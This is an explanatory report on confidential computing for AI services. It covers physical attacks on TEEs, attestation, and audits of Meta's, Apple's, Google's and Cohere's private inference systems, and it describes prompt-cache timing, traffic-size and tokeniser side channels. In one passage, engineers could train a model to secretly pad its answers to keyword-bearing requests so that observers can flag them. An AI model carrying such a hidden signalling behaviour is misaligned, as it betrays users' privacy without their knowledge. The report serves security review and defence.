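Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix TEE.fail on existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that processor updates cannot change the memory encryption, so servers now in use will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

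AMD and Intel had both treated physical attacks as out of scope before. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to fix an attack that required access to the motherboard. The security company Fortanix had warned Intel about an interposer that could replay old memory contents, a weakness close to the one DDRop exploits, and Intel said this was outside the protection its encryption offers. According to SecurityWeek, Intel responded to Battering RAM, a 2025 attack on older DDR4 memory, by pointing to an encryption feature on some Xeon processors that can add protection and by urging customers to secure their machines physically.

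This position still leaves customers protected against remote intruders and against administrators who cannot reach the server racks. One reader of *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) argued that a CPU cannot protect a whole server against physical tampering, which would require special casings like those of the security modules that banks use. Schneier had already addressed the general argument, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves should defend against.

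Which of them is right depends on what the seller promised. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that only the user's device and the selected TEEs can decrypt a request, not Meta itself. AMD, whose processors the service uses, does not claim that SEV-SNP would keep out someone with an interposer, so Meta's promise also depends on nobody tampering with the servers. Trail of Bits' audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), includes an appendix on physical threats and ways to reduce them.

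At a large cloud company, a physical attack would be hard to keep secret. Someone would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as arguing that no such company would order such an attack because a single whistleblower could ruin it. That argument is persuasive for mass surveillance of customers but weaker for an attack on a single valuable target.

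Governments are harder to rule out. The same article points to US national security letters, which require a company to hand over records and forbid it to tell its customer. The US issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Making a company tamper with its own hardware is a far greater demand, and the figure does not show how often a government could do that. De Meulemeester and colleagues still list legal compulsion among the ways an interposer could reach a server, along with dishonest technicians and tampering during delivery.

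### Proof of location and lists of approved machines

If customers have to rely on physical security, they need to know where their machine is, and an ordinary TDX quote does not contain this. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it at home and produce a quote that looks like one from Google Cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, compares what the main providers offer instead.

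| Provider | Signed proof that the machine is theirs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | yes | no memory encryption |
| Microsoft Azure | yes | the CPU's initial measurement covers Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's system |
| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential virtual machines | no; reportedly in development | quotes could come from any suitable server |
| Google Confidential Space | yes | runs only containers |
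| OVH and OpenMetal | no | quotes could come from any suitable server |

Intel has designed a general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Every processor has an identity number that appears in its quotes, and the company that houses the processor signs an endorsement containing that number. A customer checks the signatures on the quote and the endorsement and confirms that the numbers match. Resetting the processor's keys creates a new number, which invalidates old endorsements. The tools had not been released when the article appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

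*Proof of Cloud* instead uses a security chip belonging to the infrastructure's owner to attest to the machine's location, alongside the CPU's own report. The paper presents a prototype for Intel TDX. An alliance with the same name currently relies on human witnesses to confirm that a particular processor is in a particular provider's possession. It plans to adopt the paper's method and later add continuous monitoring.

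A customer can also accept only processors on a fixed list. This helps against TEE.fail because a forged quote still contains the identity of the processor whose key the attacker stole, so the customer can reject the quote if that processor is not on the list. The list could also record which GPUs belong to each server, which would let the customer reject a report from a GPU elsewhere. However, someone trustworthy has to compile the list, and participants in the IETF discussion have asked how a verifier is supposed to obtain the right identity numbers.

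Blockchain networks have been the quickest to adopt these measures. Many used to let any computer with a valid quote join, regardless of its location. According to the article's survey, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks already had further entry checks or added them.

These measures work best against strangers who tamper with their own servers. They do much less against a dishonest cloud provider, which can sign a truthful statement about a machine it has tampered with. The provider also decides which machine runs each job. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze points out that a provider that has extracted the secrets of just one machine can send a chosen customer's work there. A customer who distrusts the provider therefore needs someone else to inspect the hardware. The alliance's witnesses could do this, but they have to verify each processor individually, which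 would be very slow for a large data centre, and someone could still install an interposer after they leave.

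## What attestation tells the users and owners of a served model

If the signing keys are safe and the attestation report comes from the machine that will handle the data, the customer has a list of hashes that identify the firmware and software on that machine. The hashes do not show what the software does, so their value depends on whether someone the customer trusts has examined the code they identify.

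Users and model owners need different things from attestation. Users want to keep their prompts from everyone who runs the service, including the company that wrote its software, while model owners want to keep their weights from whoever operates the hardware.

### What a user's phone checks

Meta's Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have a language model summarise their messages, has the most detailed public record. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, and the audit by Trail of Bits describe what happens before the phone sends any messages:

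1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This shows that the request comes from a real copy of WhatsApp, but not whose copy it is.
2. The phone connects through a relay at another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
3. A load balancer picks a confidential virtual machine without knowing who the user is.
4. The virtual machine sends its attestation report, along with proof that its measurement appears in a public log signed by Cloudflare.
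5. The phone checks AMD's signature, the firmware version and Cloudflare's signature. If a check fails, it closes the connection.
6. The phone sends the request, encrypted with a key that only the phone and the virtual machine hold.

The first three steps protect against a provider that has broken into one of its own machines and wants to send a chosen customer's work there. They keep Meta from identifying users, so it can't single one out. The protection fails if Fastly and Meta pool what they know, which their contract forbids. Trail of Bits also found that Meta could have identified users by changing the encryption keys it gave them, so phones now get those keys from Fastly.

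The phone connects to a virtual machine called the Orchestrator, which checks the attestation reports of the GPU machines that run the model and passes the request to them. The phone does not check those machines itself, so the user relies on the Orchestrator's code to do it. At the time of the audit, Meta was considering sending the other measurements to the phone as well.

The user also relies on the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, to perform these checks. Attestation does not protect against a false version of the app that skips the checks.

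### What a model owner checks

A model owner who builds the virtual machine image already knows what is in it, so they don't need a public log. The owner's key broker can release the key that decrypts the weights only to that image running on an approved CPU and GPU.

The owner must then ensure that the image offers no way to copy the weights out, such as remote login or a debugging tool. Limits on outgoing traffic also help, though they protect weights much better than they protect prompts. At 1 MB per second, the 670 GB of DeepSeek R1 would take almost eight days to leave the machine, while a prompt of 4,000 characters would take about four milliseconds. These limits don't stop customers from collecting the model's answers and training an imitation on them.

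A weights file can also endanger users. Meta's servers originally loaded weights in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. A Meta engineer could have hidden code in such a file to copy users' messages. Meta then moved to vLLM, which, according to Trail of Bits, does not load weights in this format.

Users benefit when a company publishes everything, but the owner of a secret model cannot publish its weights. As a compromise, Meta puts a hash of its secret files in the public log and shows the files only to outside reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

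### Seven claims about a private service

| Claim | What attestation contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | signatures that lead back to the chip makers | signing keys that nobody has stolen, and a GPU tied to the right machine |
| The firmware is known | measurements that match the vendor's values | a minimum version, since old firmware can match too |
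| The serving code is known | a hash of the code | a public log, published software and, ideally, a reproducible build |
| The model uses these exact weights | nothing, unless measured code checks the weights' hash | a published hash that covers every file and its name |
| The service keeps no logs | a hash of the code that decides what to log | someone who reads that code and its settings |
| Nobody else can read the data | evidence that hardware isolation is on | physical security, sound code and protection against side channels |
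| The output is correct | the identity of the program that should produce it | separate tests of the model and the machine |

Attestation supports the last claim least. The chips sign their reports before the model answers, and the reports do not cover the answer. If the code, weights and settings are all known, the user can rule out a secret switch to a cheaper model, but the advertised model can still give a wrong answer. A fault during operation could also change the result without changing the start-up measurements. The Rowhammer attack that sabotaged NVIDIA's mathematics library altered code already in GPU memory, although nobody has shown that it works in confidential mode.

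### Public logs of released software

Without a public log, a company could show auditors one program and run another for a few chosen users. In Meta's system, phones send messages only to software whose hash is in the log, so every version that could receive them leaves a public trace. Meta requires that if anyone tries to weaken the protection, either the system stops or the attempt becomes publicly discoverable.

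A log therefore makes cheating easier to discover but does not prevent it. Trail of Bits calls this standard "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a while, as long as someone is likely to find it later. By then, the code may already have leaked users' messages, which cannot be undone.

Trail of Bits found several ways to bypass Meta's log before the service launched. Phones accepted entries from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored, so an engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log. Entries also never expired, which would have let an engineer bring back an old image with a known flaw. Phones now accept only trusted logs, and entries for virtual machine images expire after three weeks.

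Meta did not fix a weakness in the log's structure. Cloudflare signs the log as a series of numbered "epochs", but no epoch contained a hash of the one before it. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could show one researcher a certain entry for an epoch and later show another researcher a different one. To notice, the two would have to compare every epoch. Trail of Bits suggested linking them:

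D(X + 1) = SHA256(D(X), T(X + 1))

Here D(X) is the log's hash at epoch X, and T(X + 1) is the new entry. Each hash depends on everything before it, so two researchers with the same latest hash must have the same history. Meta replied that cheating already required two companies to cooperate and that later versions would rely on cryptographic checks instead of trust in one outside party.

### Reproducible builds

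A log entry identifies a compiled program, which is much harder to read than source code. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same file. If the build is reproducible, reviewers can read the source and use a hash to confirm that the service runs the program compiled from it.

Trail of Bits gives an example of what reviewers might otherwise miss. Meta's engineers compiled one part of the start-up firmware by hand. A dishonest engineer could change it to compare only the first 4 bytes of the operating-system kernel's hash instead of all 32. The system would behave normally in every test. But finding a malicious file that matches 4 bytes takes about:

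2^32 ≈ 4.3 billion attempts

A computer can do that quickly, but matching all 32 bytes would take around 2^256 attempts, which is impossible in practice. The engineer could then start a virtual machine that contains a backdoor, and its attestation report would match the public log.

Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each component comes from, which makes it harder for one engineer to make a change unnoticed. But when the audit ended, outsiders still could not reproduce the images, so they could not fully verify them from source code alone.

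### When a hash does not identify the weights

A hash of the weights is useful only if it covers everything that affects how the program uses them. Meta hashed each file in a folder, sorted the hashes by file name, and hashed the resulting list, but left the file names out of it.

Suppose a folder has instructions for long conversations in one file and for short conversations in another. Its hash is:

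SHA256(SHA256(long instructions) | SHA256(short instructions))

Someone could rename the file containing the long instructions to "ignored" and give its old name to the file containing the short ones. The contents stay in the same order, so the hash does not change, but the program now uses the short instructions for long conversations. An engineer could likewise place a harmful file beside the real weights, wait for reviewers to dismiss it as unused, and then rename it so that the program loads it.

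Packing the folder into a single archive before hashing it would solve this. Meta left the flaw in place, arguing that its secret files cannot contain executable code and that its internal reviews make the attack less likely.

Even a perfect hash shows only that a secret model is the one the reviewers received, and that everyone who checks the same hash gets the same model. Users cannot learn from the hash how the model behaves.

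### Approved software can still leak

The worst flaws in Meta's system would have exposed messages while every attestation check passed. When a virtual machine started, it loaded settings from a host-supplied disk that the measurement did not cover. As Trail of Bits explains, one setting could make the system load a malicious library, the same method that let containers escape through NVIDIA's toolkit. The library could then copy every message into the logs. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and checks their contents.

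The hardware tables that the host provides at start-up were also unmeasured, which left Meta vulnerable to the BadAML attack. A new bootloader now checks them.

The auditors also found that when they changed one of Meta's secret files, the verification program reported an error but the main service started anyway. Testing only with correct files would not reveal this kind of flaw, so Trail of Bits recommends testing with bad ones too.

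Meta's virtual machines turned on confidential mode in their GPUs but did not verify the GPUs' attestation reports. An engineer could have connected a device that imitated a confidential GPU, recorded the data and passed it to a real GPU with protection off. Each virtual machine now checks its GPUs before the service starts and shuts down if they fail the check.

Some data leaves the protected environment by design. Meta's white paper describes a web search feature that has to turn part of a private request into a search query, and logs, performance figures and remote diagnostics that engineers need to keep the service running. Attestation can show that the approved version of the code handling this data is running, but reviewers have to check whether that code removes private details. Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could see or keep user data on its servers, but did not review a planned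 log filter.

### The deployed services compared

| Service | Who can inspect the software | What the user's side checks | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | anyone, as published binaries; source code for some parts | that each machine's measurements match a public log | bug bounty, and an examination of controls over how Apple sets up machines |
| Google's Private AI Compute | auditors with access to Google's code; the session library is public | an attested session, with further checks between Google's own machines | NCC Group, 2025 |
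| Meta's Private Processing | researchers, as binaries; contracted reviewers for weights and prompts | CPU report, firmware version and public log | NCC Group and Trail of Bits, 2025 |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | customers have to ask Cohere | result from Intel's attestation service | customers have to ask Cohere |

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024, on its own chips, for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. An iPhone encrypts the key to its request so that only machines with approved measurements can decrypt it, according to Apple's text reproduced on ComputerBase. In *Private Cloud Compute*, quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, including the operating system.

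Apple also released source code for the part that creates and checks attestations, under a licence that allows only analysis. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports rewards from $50,000 for people who find flaws. Apple commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that prepares the machines. Such an examination tests whether a company follows its procedures, so it does not replace a review of the code.

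In June 2026, Apple began running some of this work on Google Cloud, using Intel CPUs with TDX and, according to NVIDIA, Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Google operates the hardware, but Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures that address the forged reports of 2025. A public ledger lists every Google machine in the service, so a key stolen from some other computer should not be enough to get a forged report accepted. The most sensitive parts also need attestation from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who can forge Intel's reports would also have to defeat another company's chip.

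In addition to using confidential computing, Apple includes the host's software in what it must inspect and publish. The design of an ordinary confidential virtual machine assumes that the host is hostile and does not check what runs there. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026. Most public information about the new arrangement comes from the companies that built it, including the account by Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google.

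Google's Private AI Compute runs on tensor processing units (TPUs), the company's own AI chips. Google describes their protection as comparable to that of a typical TEE. Only attested programs run on the machines, administrators cannot get into them, and the machines check one another before they exchange data.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says the review began with the overall design and moved on to selected components. These included the Oak Session Library, which sets up attested connections, and the rules on what data the system may send out. InfoQ (2025) reported that the audit confirmed the design meets privacy and security guidelines. NCC Group (2025) was more cautious, noting limits in its coverage of several components, including the attestation between the front-end servers and the machines that run the model.

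**Meta** had two audits before launch. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent a total of 12 working weeks on one of them and found 28 problems, eight of high severity. Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four. The other eight were of low severity or classified by Trail of Bits as informational. Two of the partly fixed problems were of high severity: outsiders cannot reproduce the images, and attestation does not prove that a CPU is in Meta's possession. Meta now publishes the identities of its CPUs, but it adds each one on first use, without evidence that nobody had tampered with it earlier.

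NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on Meta's summarisation service covers the other audit. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, the audit took 115 working days and supported the design but warned about its dependence on outside parties. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings. These show how many details have to be right, but their number is a poor measure of how safe a service is, since Meta allowed unusually deep access and published the results.

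*Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta is extending the system to its AI glasses, where it is meant to protect stored data as well as data in use. Storage raises the question of who can later obtain the keys to the data, which the WhatsApp audits did not have to answer because that version was designed to keep nothing after a session.

Cohere, an AI company that sells mainly to businesses, offers a hosted service built on confidential virtual machines and GPUs. Cohere's *Security Model* says that the cloud company, the software platform, the model supplier and Cohere itself could all normally read a request. The service is meant to prevent all of them from doing so. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel's Trust Authority as the verifier. A customer who checks Intel's token still needs to know which measurements to expect and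 who outside Cohere has examined the code behind them.

Even a well-built service of this kind weakens the usual guarantee for private messages. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, point out that secure messaging assumes that only the participants can see a conversation. Ordinary end-to-end encryption prevents any server from reading the messages, whereas Private Processing has a server read them, so their privacy depends on the chip makers, the code and the data centre. Meta accepts in its white paper that the technology "requires different security guarantees" and presents it as an option for tasks that a phone cannot handle.

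### Protecting weights at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have their own reason to adopt these systems, which is to protect their model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for this approach. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, presents it as a way to protect both model weights and user data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives weight security as one of two main reasons to use the approach, but describes technology that the company is still researching and building.

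*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why protecting users' prompts and protecting model weights fit together. It proposes encrypting the weights so that only the protected area can decrypt them. A thief inside the company would then have to defeat the same barriers that keep staff from reading users' prompts. The author gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

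The essay also argues that nobody could use a subpoena to obtain users' queries from the provider. That is true of data the provider cannot reach, but a government might instead order the provider to change the software. Users' devices would refuse an unlogged version, and reviewers could find a logged one. This protection depends on how well reviewers can understand what they find in the log.

Confidential serving also has a limited benefit for weights, because it protects only the copies used for serving. A laboratory needs its weights for training, testing and further research too, and an intruder would look for the least protected copy.

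### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Some leaks remain even if the hardware is sound and the code works as intended. One comes from reusing the KV cache. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, a serving program can reuse the stored results and skip that part of prefill, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

If users share this cache, an attacker can send a guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone has recently sent the same text. Suppose the GPU processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second. A 2,000-token document then takes 0.2 seconds if it is new and almost no time if it is in the cache, a difference that is easy to measure over the internet. A match of 16 tokens saves only 1.6 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays can hide. The attacker can't simply repeat the measurement, because the first attempt puts the guess into the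 cache.

The method therefore works best on text that the attacker can mostly predict, such as a standard form with one unknown field. If the field has 1,000 possible values and comes near the start of the form, the attacker needs at most 1,000 guesses, and all the text after the field increases the time saved by a correct guess.

Giving each user a separate cache stops this. The service then has to process a document again for every user who sends it, but it can still share the cache for the fixed instructions it gives the model for every user. Attestation can help users if the measured settings show that caches are separate. None of Trail of Bits' 28 findings concerns prompt caches, and Meta moved to vLLM, which supports this kind of reuse, after the main part of the audit.

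### What encrypted traffic reveals by its size

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its length. It adds a fixed number of bytes, so an observer can subtract them and learn how long the original was. If a service sends each token in its own packet, the observer learns the length of every token in the answer. Sending several tokens together reveals less, but makes the text appear in bursts.

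Trail of Bits describes how the operator could deliberately use the length of answers to reveal which requests contain certain keywords. Meta's engineers could train a model to add thousands of invisible characters to its answers to those requests. The user would notice nothing, but anyone watching the encrypted traffic could pick out the unusually long answers. The model's hash would be in the public log, but reviewers would have to test the model to discover this behavior.

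Padding makes answers of similar length look identical. Trail of Bits suggests a scheme such as Padmé, which rounds lengths up by an amount that grows with the message. For a length L, it calculates:

E = ⌊log₂ L⌋, S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1

It then rounds L up to a multiple of 2^(E − S). For an answer of 1,000 bytes, E is 9 and S is 4, so the step is 2^5 = 32 bytes and the padded length is 1,024. Every answer from 993 to 1,024 bytes is padded to this same length, so an observer can't tell them apart by size, and the padding adds at most 31 bytes.

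This protects against an observer who compares ordinary answers, but an answer ten times as long would still stand out. To block the keyword attack, a service also needs a strict maximum length, which Trail of Bits recommends too. Meta had not added padding when the audit ended, and replied that the attack would be sophisticated and would reveal very little about unidentified users. Meta says in its current white paper that it hides the size of traffic between the Orchestrator and models that classify requests, where a short reply might reveal the result.

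### Other leaks around a sound system

Timing can also reveal who is using a service. NCC Group found that, under certain conditions, an attacker could identify users from timing in the relay that hides their addresses from Google. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google considers the risk low because many people use the system at once, which makes one person's traffic hard to follow. Meta gave a similar answer about a timing risk in its anonymous credentials. Both answers are reasonable for a busy service but weaker for a new feature or a region with few users.

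The tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, can leak too. Meta's version looked up each piece of text in a table, reading a part of the table that depended on the text. AMD's SEV-SNP does not hide the pattern of these reads from the host, which can run the virtual machine one instruction at a time and watch which parts of the CPU's cache it uses. Trail of Bits did not attempt this attack, so nobody knows how much text it would recover from Meta's service. The auditors suggested rearranging the table at random for each message, or tokenising the text on the phone. Meta has left the tokeniser unchanged, but it has disabled the feature that lets two programs share a CPU core, which makes the attack slower.

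An eavesdropper can also record encrypted requests now and keep them until a quantum computer can break the key exchange. Meta's system did not yet use methods meant to resist this when Trail of Bits reviewed it, although Apple and Signal had already adopted such methods for their messaging services. Meta replied that it was working on the change, and that its anonymous routing makes it hard to know whose traffic to record.
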